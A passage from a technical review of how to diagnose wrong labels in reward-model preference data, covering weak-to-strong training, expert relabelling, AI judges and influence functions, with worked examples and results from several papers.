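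Misfit is attractive as a diagnostic because it can be measured without correct labels. However, a large misfit cannot show whether the student differs from the weak labels because it does not reproduce their errors or because it is too limited to learn the right rule. The first theorem rules out the second cause by assumption. A misfit of zero is easier to interpret because it means the student has copied all of the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes.

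Goel and colleagues found a related pattern across 12 pairs of models. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, which suggests the gain comes from knowledge the supervisor lacks.

### Reducing the copying of errors

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to remove the supervisor's mistakes before the student could learn them. They worked on maths problems, with a small chat model as the supervisor and a much larger model from the same series as the student. Their method has two stages:

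1. The supervisor answers each question ten times. The student trains only on questions where the most common answer is frequent enough.
2. The trained student answers the discarded questions in the same way. Its most consistent answers join the first set, and a fresh copy of the large model trains on both.

| Share of the gap recovered | All weak labels | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
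| Llama 3 on GSM8K | 7% | 99% | 121% |
| Llama 3 on MATH | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| Deepseek on GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| Deepseek on MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

Figures above 100% mean that the student did better than the same model trained on the correct answers. They can make the improvement look larger than it was, because some of the gaps were small. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%.

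The second stage exists because strict filtering removes hard questions as well as wrong answers. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, average difficulty on a five-point scale fell from 3.48 to 2.66, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Beyond a certain point, the student model performed worse even though its training labels were cleaner. A developer who saw accuracy fall after this kind of filtering might wrongly conclude that the removed labels had been correct.

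The method may work less well for preferences. A model that makes an arithmetic error often gets a different answer on the next attempt, so inconsistency reveals the error. But a judge that prefers longer responses may choose the longer one all ten times, and the filter would keep those labels.

Later work on preferences had more success, at least in the laboratory. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two people spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a chat preference dataset, and the best method recovered 23% of the gap. A team of nine AI agents then reached 97% in five days. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they had feedback from the correct labels that a developer would not normally have. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by 0.5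 points, which was within the noise.

### Weak labels and unfamiliar preferences

A student can also do well on new pairs from its own dataset but fail on pairs from another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained a small reward model, the supervisor, on half of the training data. The supervisor then relabelled the other half, and they trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. The Llama supervisor had 1 billion parameters and the Qwen3 supervisor had 1.7 billion, while both students had 8 billion. They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

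On their own datasets, the students were on average 1.01 percentage points less accurate than large models trained on the original labels. On the other datasets, they were 6.37 points behind large models trained on those datasets' own labels.

To find out how much of this gap came from the weak labels, Le and colleagues added a third model for comparison, a large one trained on the original labels of the student's dataset. One case shows how the split works:

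| Llama reward model | Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|
| 8 billion, trained on this dataset's own labels | 72.64% |
| 8 billion, trained on HelpSteer3's original labels | 60.98% |
| 8 billion, trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3 | 54.42% |

Of the full 18.22-point gap, 11.66 points remain even with HelpSteer3's original labels, so they come from moving between datasets. The weak labels account for the other 6.56 points. Averaged over all the transfers, moving between datasets accounts for 5.22 points and the weak labels for 1.15, so replacing the weak labels with the originals would have closed less than a fifth of the average gap.

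Students trained on original labels were not always more accurate than those trained on weak labels. When Qwen3 students trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data were tested on HelpSteer3, the one with weak labels was right on 67.2% of pairs and the one with original labels on 65.4%. The share of the gap recovered was unreliable on Anthropic's helpfulness data because the gap was so small. The larger Qwen3 model with original labels was only 0.26 points more accurate than its small supervisor, so a student that beat the supervisor by 0.45 points was counted as recovering 173% of the gap.

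Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset overwrites general knowledge from pretraining. They added a penalty, ANCHOR, that keeps the student's internal representation of each response close to that of an untouched copy of the model. It reduced the part of the gap due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The students then nearly matched models trained on the original labels, but both were about 5 points behind models trained on the target dataset.

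That remaining gap has no single cause, since the datasets differ in their prompts, response lengths, judges and judging criteria. For example, HelpSteer3 records graded preferences from several human annotators, while UltraFeedback uses ratings from GPT-4. A reward model may score badly on another dataset because the text is unfamiliar, or because the model correctly learned a different standard for what makes a response better.

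## What does relabelling by experts settle?

Experts can check directly whether a recorded label is wrong, whereas the earlier tests gave only indirect evidence. They judge the pair without relying on the original raters or on models that learned from them. But finding a wrong label does not show that it made the reward model fail. To find out whether it did, developers have to correct the labels and retrain the model.

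### Setting up the check

A sound check has four steps:

1. Sample pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the recorded label, and add a random control sample of pairs on which the two agree.
2. Mix the two groups, shuffle the order of the responses, and hide both the label and the model's choice.
3. Ask several experts to judge each pair independently, with "tie" and "cannot tell" among the options.
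4. Record how often the experts agree, and only then let them discuss the pairs on which they differ.

If the pairs come from the training data, the reward model should again be one that has not trained on them.

*PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, followed much of this design. Its annotators saw neither the original labels nor the automated judgements, and they could say they were uncertain. But the researchers had reworded 107 of the 200 pairs of situations beforehand, and both annotators reversed the original label on 16 of those. They confirmed the original label on all 93 unchanged pairs. Rewording a pair can change its right answer, so the 16 reversals are not evidence against the original labels. Experts should therefore judge the pairs exactly as the first raters saw them.

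The option to mark a tie matters more when experts are checking labels than in ordinary data collection. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) left it out so that annotators would look harder for small differences. In a check, forced choices create apparent label errors. If the two responses are equally good in 20% of pairs, experts who must choose will contradict the label on about half of these, so about 10% of all labels will look wrong. Annotators often mark ties when they can. In MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair, about 26% of annotations are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

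Discussion can remove careless mistakes. In *EditScore* (2025), a paper on reward models for image editing, discussion raised the rate of full agreement among experts by about 12% on one criterion. But experts may defer to a confident colleague, so their independent votes are a better measure of how reliable they are.

### Why the disagreements are a misleading sample

Suppose a reward model is right on 85% of 1,000 pairs, 10% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent:

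| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 765 | 85 |
| Model wrong | 135 | 15 |

The model and the label disagree on 220 pairs, and the label is wrong in 85 of them (39%). A developer who checked only those pairs would think the label error rate was almost four times what it is. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to find "potentially misaligned" labels in public datasets. In this example, most of the labels found that way would be correct.

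On another 15 pairs, the model and the label are both wrong. They agree, so a check of disagreements never includes these pairs. This hidden group is small only because the errors are independent. A model that has learned the raters' bias repeats their mistakes, which moves wrong labels out of the disagreements and into the hidden group. The next table keeps the model at 85% accuracy and the labels at 10% wrong, and changes only how many of the 100 wrong labels the model shares:

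| | Independent errors | Model shares 60 | Model shares all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 220 | 130 | 50 |
| Wrong labels among them | 85 | 40 | 0 |
| Wrong labels where model and label agree | 15 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong labels expected in 200 control pairs | 4 | 14 | 21 |

In the last column, experts who checked only the disagreements would confirm every label. The developer would then blame the model for all 150 of its errors, although 100 of them match errors in the labels. The experts would discover this problem only by also checking the control sample.

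Medical researchers use the same shortcut, called discrepancy analysis, to compare a new test with an imperfect older one. They apply a third test only to patients on whom the first two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. The table shows this bias. A developer who corrected only the disagreements and assumed all other labels were right would estimate the model's accuracy at 86.5% in the first column and 95% in the last, when it is 85% in both. Modified versions of the method also retest some of the patients on whom the two tests agree.

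Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two models. In a simulation in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference strongly biased the measured difference between two tests only when one test's errors, but not the other's, were strongly correlated with the reference's errors. Similarly, a reward model trained on labels from the raters who labelled the test set could have an unfair advantage over one trained on labels from elsewhere.

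For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers asked people to judge random pairs from public datasets. People rejected the label 57% of the time when an older 8-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with it, and 31% of the time when the model agreed. Some of these rejections must be annotators' mistakes, but many labels were clearly wrong even when the model agreed with them. A stricter filter, which used two of the project's reward models, separated the two groups of pairs much better, with rejection rates of 92% for disagreement and 14% for agreement. Those two models were trained on labels that the project's annotators had checked or guided, so some of this agreement with people was to be expected.

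### Did the wrong labels cause the failure?

A wrong label in the test set can make a model's correct choice count as a failure. If the wrong label is in the training set, the model may have learned a wrong rule from it, or it may have done no harm. Correcting a 10% flip rate helps about as much as collecting 56% more pairs, according to the formula for random flips given earlier, so a model that already has enough pairs would hardly benefit.

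The direct test is a label swap. Developers train the same base model twice on the same pairs in the same order, once with the original labels and once with expert labels, then compare the two models on separate pairs that experts have labelled. If the failure disappears with the expert labels, the original labels helped to cause it. Each version needs several random seeds, because retraining alone changes some of a model's choices. Le and colleagues made a similar swap when they compared original and weak labels, but theirs made the labels worse.

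If swapping in expert labels changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. When experts have corrected only the pairs where the model disagrees with the label, the wrong labels that the model agrees with are still in the training data. In the last column of the table, experts would have nothing to correct, so the retrained model would fail exactly as before and seem to have a capacity limit. Choosing pairs by the suspected cause is safer. If irrelevant citations misled the raters, experts should relabel all the training pairs with such citations, or a random sample large enough to matter, regardless of which response the model prefers. Correcting an equal number of other pairs gives a baseline for comparison.

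The experts also have to relabel the test set. A model that has copied the raters' bias scores better on the original test labels, as in the citation example, so a successful correction would appear to make the model worse.

Developers often delete doubtful pairs instead of correcting them, which is cheaper. But deletion also changes the amount and mix of data, so it does not isolate the effect of the labels. Even when only the labels change, an improvement does not rule out a capacity limit. A few wrong labels about chemistry might cause errors in a model that has learned little chemistry but not in one that has learned more. In that case, either correcting the labels or increasing the model's capacity would work.

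### Better labels or more of them

The closest thing to a label swap on a large scale comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Its researchers gathered public preference pairs, and a team of fewer than 20 annotators checked some of the labels. AI judges then labelled many more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the researchers compared reward models trained on three versions of the data:

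| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Only pairs whose label the reviewers confirmed | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with the label reversed | 83.0 |

The first improvement, of 6.8 points, came with less data, so it cannot be due to more data. The second is harder to interpret because the reversed pairs added data as well as corrected labels. The third version also left out pairs that the reviewers could not settle, so it does not contain exactly the same pairs as the first. When AI judges and a reward model did the filtering and reversing without human labels, the scores were only 74.2 and 74.5.

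In these experiments, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while scores kept rising as the researchers added curated pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the dataset, scored higher than the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A further experiment shows what made the human labels useful. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time:

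| What the annotators had | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may be due to chance. Just asking people to reread the pairs seems to achieve little. Most of the benefit came when they could look up facts and run code.

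Comparisons between whole datasets are weaker evidence, because the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, it scored 80.3% when trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 carefully labelled pairs, and between 54.6% and 59.7% when trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the original HelpSteer. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites these results as a sign that noisy labels hold a reward model back, but HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger language models than the original HelpSteer's.

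The ranking does not hold everywhere, either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* trained reward models separately on many public datasets. Training on HelpSteer2 gave an average score of 63.6 across seven benchmarks, while training on a version of the AI-labelled UltraFeedback gave 68.8. HelpSteer2's careful labels may not make up for its small size.

### How far to trust the experts

*Multimodal RewardBench* hired specialists in mathematics and 30 college subjects at $250 an hour. Three of them judged each response, and the majority decided. In pilot rounds, some annotators had objected to trivial or ambiguous details, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told them to look for major errors and omissions, and the share of unanimous judgements about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75.

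If three annotators err independently at the same rate e, they all agree with probability 1 − 3e(1 − e). The two shares then correspond to individual error rates of about 15% and 9%. A majority vote would be wrong on about 6% of items before the change and 2.4% after.

Part of the improvement may come from asking an easier question. Under the new instructions, a response with a minor mistake can count as correct. The new labels are more consistent, but they are further from the target preference if the developers want a reward model to penalise minor mistakes.

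Even a 2.4% expert error rate is a problem in the control sample. In the example with independent errors, only 15 of the 780 pairs on which model and label agree have wrong labels. Experts who erred on 2.4% of pairs would also reject about 18 correct labels among these 780, so more than half of the labels they rejected would be correct. A second group of experts should therefore recheck every control label that the first group rejects. This would add to the cost of the first review, which is about $26,000 if three experts check 220 disagreements and 200 control pairs at $250 an hour and five minutes per judgement.

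High agreement in a finished dataset can also be misleading, because its builders choose which judgements to keep. In HelpSteer2, Cohen's kappa for helpfulness, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Clearer guidelines contributed, but Wang, Dong and colleagues also used up to five annotators per response and kept the three who agreed most, removed unreliable annotators, and dropped responses with widely different ratings. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

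Keeping only the most similar votes can produce agreement even when people choose at random. If five people choose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three always make the same choice, so the three most similar votes agree perfectly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843 by selecting the most similar votes and removing pairs on which those votes still differed widely. The lower figure better indicates how well one annotator's judgement predicts another's.

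Experts can agree and still apply the wrong standard. They don't know what the user who wrote the prompt had in mind, and they may care more about accuracy or less about tone than that user does. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* protocol tells annotators to follow criteria that language models drafted for each pair. This makes the labels more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that the protocol may miss minority preferences. Sometimes there is no single standard to apply. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), annotators clearly preferred opposite responses in 11% of examples in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

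Some responses are also too hard for the experts. Wang, Dong and colleagues filtered out prompts containing code because their annotators could not judge it. The Skywork annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. Specialists notice more errors. Those who reviewed samples for *Multimodal RewardBench* found flawed reasoning in about 40% of the knowledge and maths samples with correct final answers, all of which would have passed a check against an answer key. An expert check that drops the hardest pairs gives developers little evidence about capacity limits, because a limited model is most likely to fail on those pairs.

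### AI judges as relabellers

AI judges are cheaper than specialists and can be better at checking maths, code and facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* relabelled its own human-checked pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the existing labels. On objective pairs, AI judges alone agreed with 75% of the labels, people without AI tools with 81%, and AI judges guided by similar human-labelled examples with 93%. On subjective pairs, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The comparison favours the guided AI judges because people with AI tools had made the existing labels, and the guiding examples came from the same set.

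Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested how much AI judges agree with one another. They asked four language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, and supplied passages that sometimes contained the answer and sometimes did not. Four AI judges then assessed each of the 2,400 responses:

| What they judged | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
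|---|---|---|
| Whether the response attempts an answer | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Whether the answer is correct | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Whether it is complete | 91.5% | 0.722 |
| Whether the passages support it (faithfulness) | 84.3% | 0.379 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two judges. The judges could compare answers with a reference when assessing correctness, but for faithfulness they had to check each claim against the passages. Kappa is also low because 86% of the answers were labelled "fully supported", so judges would agree 74.7% of the time by chance. In an extreme case from *PairPref*, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of zero. Still, the judges in the legal study often disagreed about which answers were unsupported, and a relabelling exercise needs to find those answers.

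Franzone and colleagues turned one AI judge's assessments into 1,220 preference pairs, then checked whether the other judges' assessments led to the same labels. They did for 91.7% of the pairs. Only 1.2% of the labels reversed, and the remaining pairs no longer had a winner. But 957 of the pairs depended only on whether each response attempted an answer, and 99.8% of those labels stayed the same. This implies that only about 62% stayed the same among the other 263 pairs, which depended on what the answers said. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among AI judges does not replace validation by legal experts.

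Here too, the labels were correct, but the training data had a problem that an expert checking only the labels would not have found. Refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100, so length could interfere with learning which response was better. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the original pairs raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 61.9%. Accuracy reached 81.8% when the researchers rewrote the responses to similar lengths and kept the labels the same. The test pairs contained similar rewrites, which may account for some of the gain.

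Unanimous AI judges can be wrong as well. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people checked 50 pairs on which three AI judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split. The people reached a consensus on 31 of the unanimous pairs and contradicted the AI label on 7 of those. They reached a consensus on 19 of the split pairs and contradicted the AI majority on 8. The judges' unanimity was a useful sign that a label was right, but a developer who sent only the split pairs to people would have missed 7 of the 15 contradictions.

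The same caution applies to systems that divide the work automatically. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues describe a router that assigns each pair to either a person or a language model for labelling. If a developer uses such a router for relabelling, experts should still judge a random sample of the pairs it assigns to the language model.

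## Can influence functions trace an error to the labels behind it?

Experts can relabel only a small part of a large dataset, so developers need a way to choose which pairs to relabel. Influence functions estimate how much each training pair contributed to a particular error, so developers could use them to find the labels responsible.

The direct way to test whether a pair caused an error is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the error changes. This is very slow. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on more efficient attribution methods, measured the effect of removing each of 50 examples from the training data of GPT-2 small. Retraining gives slightly different results each time, so the experiment averaged over 50 random seeds and needed 2,550 training runs. An influence function replaces this retraining with a calculation on one trained model.

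### Deriving the score

The model's parameters are θ, the loss on training pair i is ℓᵢ(θ), and the average loss over all n training pairs is R(θ).

1. Give pair i a little extra weight, ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + εℓᵢ(θ). Call the resulting parameters θ(ε).
2. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate with respect to ε, then set ε to zero. This gives H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. So dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.
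4. Choose a validation set of pairs with trusted labels, and let L_val be the model's loss on it. By the chain rule, L_val changes at the rate

I(i) = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

A positive score means that extra weight on pair i would raise the validation loss, so the pair is harmful, while a negative score means that the pair helps. Some papers use the opposite signs. Removing the pair corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in validation loss is −I(i)/n.

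The two gradients measure whether the training pair and the validation set pull the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. It shrinks the pair's effect where the training loss curves steeply, because a single pair can barely move the parameters there, and allows a much larger effect where the loss is nearly flat.

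### An example with three pairs

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, θ, and scores each response as θ times the number of correct facts in it. It trains on three pairs of responses. In each pair, one response has one more correct fact than the other. The raters chose the response with more correct facts in the first two pairs, but the third label is flipped.

The Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(θ) for each of the first two pairs and −log σ(−θ) for the third, which is the flipped pair. The average loss is lowest when σ(θ) = 2/3, so θ is about 0.69. Its second derivative there is 2/9, so H⁻¹ is 4.5. The gradient of the loss is −1/3 for a correctly labelled validation pair with the same difference in facts, and 2/3 for the flipped pair. The flipped pair's score is therefore −(−1/3) × 4.5 × (2/3) = 1.

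| Training pair | Gradient | Score if the validation label is correct | Score if the validation label is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, correct label | −1/3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Second, correct label | −1/3 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Third, flipped label | +2/3 | +1 | −2 |

Influence functions identify the flipped training pair when the validation label is correct, but if that label is also flipped, they score both correct pairs as harmful and the flipped pair as helpful.

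The scores are less accurate about the size of an effect. Removing the flipped pair lowers the validation loss by 0.41, but the predicted drop is 0.33. Removing a correct pair raises the loss by 0.29, compared with a predicted 0.17. The formula is derived for a very small change in weight, and removing one pair of three is a large change. Removing one pair from a dataset of thousands is much closer to a very small change.

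### Approximating the inverse Hessian

H⁻¹ can change the ranking of the pairs only if the model has more than one parameter, because with one parameter it is a single positive number. But with many parameters, it becomes impossible to compute. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a reward model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a relatively small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. Even so, the model had 42 million trainable parameters, so the Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries.

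Researchers therefore approximate it. Their methods differ but usually begin with damping, which adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of H so that the inverse exists even where the loss is flat.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, avoid computing the inverse. They need only the vector x = (H + λI)⁻¹g for the gradient g of each validation pair, so they solve (H + λI)x = g with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Each step multiplies H by a vector, which software can do without storing H. Once x is known, scoring each training pair takes one dot product.

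Min and colleagues build on DataInf, which treats H as an average of simple matrices, each made from one training pair's gradient. Each simple matrix is easy to invert, so DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. This introduces an approximation error. For the numbers 1 and 3, for example, the average of the inverses is 0.67, but the inverse of the average is 0.5. In the worst case, the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer.

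DataInf needs every training pair's gradient, which would take 15.6 terabytes for 100,000 pairs. Min and colleagues compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. They shuffle the numbers, reverse the signs of about half at random, and sum them in equal-sized groups. This roughly preserves the gradients' dot products, which are all DataInf uses. Compression took 11.1 hours for 100,000 pairs, and computing the scores then took 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for the original method. Compression barely affected how well the scores detected flipped labels.

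The crudest approximation replaces H with the identity matrix. The score then measures only the similarity of the two gradients.

### Finding planted biases

To test whether the scores can find systematic label errors, Min and colleagues planted some in two sets of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. For length bias, they made every label in a fifth of the pairs favour the longer response, which flipped 6.56% of the set's labels. For sycophancy, they had two AI models rate each response for sycophancy, then flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour the more sycophantic response.

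The researchers trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each set and scored every training pair. The length validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response, and the sycophancy validation set contained 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic one.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair has a higher score than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing gives 0.5. The influence scores reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. None of the alternatives based on the reward model's confidence or internal activations exceeded 0.62.

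A rule based on length alone is a tougher baseline. All the planted length errors favour the longer response, so flagging every pair in which the longer response won would catch them all. People chose the longer response in 57% of the full set of validation pairs. If the training pairs were similar before any labels were flipped, the rule would also flag about 60% of the unflipped pairs, for an AUC of about 0.7. The influence scores beat that, but by a much smaller margin than in the published comparison.

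An AUC of 0.80 also leaves a lot of work for reviewers, because flipped labels are rare. At the threshold that catches 80% of the planted length errors, the method flags about 5,500 of the 15,000 pairs, and only about 14% of those are planted errors. For sycophancy, it flags about 7,800 pairs, and 6% are planted errors. Reviewers checking at random would need to go through 12,000 pairs to find the same share. Some of the other flagged labels are probably mistakes by the original raters, so these percentages understate how many flagged labels are wrong.

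Min and colleagues also asked two AI judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, to pick the better response in each pair. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence scores detected more of the planted errors than either judge did. They beat GPT-4o by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and Gemini by 25.6% and 11.9%. Both judges are far weaker than current models, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI judges today. The judges also saw only three examples of the desired standard, although giving Gemini up to 50 did not help.

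### Checking real labels

The more important test used the original, unaltered labels. Min and colleagues took the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores and 100 random pairs, hid the labels, and asked four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, which response in each pair was more helpful.

| Pairs checked | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 flagged | 47 | 38 | 15 |
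| Length, 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 flagged | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The flagged labels were wrong much more often than the random ones, so experts can use the scores to find real errors. But more than a third of the flagged labels were right. A correct label can be harmful if the model learns the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a long answer deserves to win because it is more accurate. A reward model that cannot judge accuracy may learn only that long answers win, which raises its loss on pairs where the short answer is better. In that case, the score flags a correct label, but the problem is a capacity limit.

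To see whether correcting labels improves the model, Min and colleagues reversed the labels with the highest scores in the corrupted datasets and retrained it. The last column below combines their two groups of validation pairs:

| Training labels | Accuracy where the shorter response is better | Accuracy where the longer response is better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |
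| With planted length errors | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| Top 6.56% then reversed | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| Top 9.84% then reversed | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |

Reversing the labels raised accuracy on the first group by 14 points, but Min and colleagues had used that group to compute the scores, so the method had chosen the labels whose reversal should help there. Accuracy on the other group fell, and no version did better than guessing on all pairs together. The reversal mostly moved the model's preference from longer responses towards shorter ones. The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Accuracy on both groups combined rose from 64% to 70%, slightly above the 68% for the original labels, though the test had only 321 pairs.

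### An expert and a novice

Influence scores might also help raters correct their overall way of judging responses. Min and colleagues simulated this with HelpSteer2, whose annotators rated each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An imaginary expert, Alice, gives the most weight to correctness and counts verbosity against a response. A novice, Bob, uses the same ratings but weights them differently and rewards verbosity. Alice has time to label only about 430 pairs, while Bob labels 8,218. The researchers tried five versions of Bob, which on average agreed with Alice on 73% of Bob's pairs.

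They trained a reward model on Bob's labels and scored each of his pairs by its effect on the loss for Alice's pairs. They then split his pairs into a more harmful and a less harmful half, fitted a simple classifier to separate the halves by their ratings, and used the classifier's weights as Bob's new weights.

Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. The small gain could mean that the old labels had done little harm, or that the model or the amount of data was limiting accuracy.

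The simulation makes Bob's task easy because he and Alice agree on every individual rating, so he only has to learn how to combine them. A real novice might not notice that a response is incorrect, and new weights would not fix that. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that a real rater would not revise their approach by studying thousands of scores.

### The validation set supplies the standard

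All these results depend on the choice of validation set, but the set can be small. Fifty pairs were enough to reach nearly the full AUC for length bias, and about 100 were enough for sycophancy. An expert could label that many in a day.

Choosing the wrong pairs hurts error detection much more than having too few. Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, again choosing pairs in which the shorter response was better, and the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.620. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and vary widely, while those in HH-RLHF are mostly simple questions. A developer who borrows trusted labels from another dataset may therefore miss most of the errors.

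The AUC was 0.202 with HH-RLHF pairs in which people had preferred the longer response. Guessing would give 0.5, so the scores still separated the two kinds of label, but in the wrong direction. The same reversal happened in the three-pair example when the validation label was flipped. An influence function finds training labels that depart from the investigator's standard, but it does not test whether that standard is right.

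Influence functions need a validation set that doesn't share the training data's systematic errors, which rules out an ordinary held-out set. If irrelevant citations misled the raters in both sets, the method would tend to mark the biased labels as helpful and the correct ones as harmful. Developers therefore have to suspect a particular bias before they can build a validation set that exposes it.

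One variant, self-influence, needs no validation set because it measures a training pair's effect on its own loss. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), mislabelled examples often have strong self-influence because the model has to adjust to fit them, while other examples help it fit the correct ones. In the three-pair example, the flipped pair lowers its own loss at a rate of 2, while each correct pair lowers its own at a rate of 0.5. Self-influence suits random errors better than systematic ones, which reinforce one another and so may not stand out.

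Even a good validation set is only a sample. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models directly on preference pairs with DPO. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by how much each pair was predicted to help on a validation set, then continued training on each third separately. The least helpful third made the models worse on new pairs, as expected. The most helpful third lowered the loss at first but then raised it, and the middle third gave the steadiest improvement. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest scores overfit the validation set. They also found that a pair can help one model and harm another, so a harmful score depends on the model as well as the label.

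### How reliable are the scores?

The derivation assumes that training has reached a unique minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large neural networks. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, argue that this distorts the scores, making them depend on when training stopped and include biases that the base model already had. In the three-pair example, if training stopped at θ = 0, the scores would be −1, −1 and +1, and the flipped pair would stand out less than it does at the minimum.

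Wu and colleagues correct for this by averaging the scores over several stages of training and subtracting the base model's scores. They tested the method by tracing false statements in language models' summaries to the training examples that caused them, with an average AUC of 0.916. The correction could matter for reward models, which developers often train for a single pass, but the test did not include any.

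If the model is not at a minimum, it is unclear what the scores measure. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that a common damped version estimates what would happen if training continued from the current model with one example's weight changed and a penalty for moving far from the current parameters and outputs. It does not estimate the effect of retraining without that example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for large language models. The scores therefore measure something slightly different from what a developer needs to find out whether different labels would have produced a different reward model.

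Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate an example's effect on the whole range of models that random training could produce, even if the loss has many minima. They also show that an example can greatly change how much the results vary between runs while hardly changing the average, so scores from a single run may be misleading.

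#### A negative result from 2024

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, gave a mostly negative answer. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then tried to identify which training examples explained its harmful answers. With 20 harmless examples, the example ranked highest by DataInf, an influence-function method, was harmful 92.5% of the time. With 230 harmless examples, this fell to 7.3%. A simpler method, which looks for training examples with similar internal representations, stayed above 97%.

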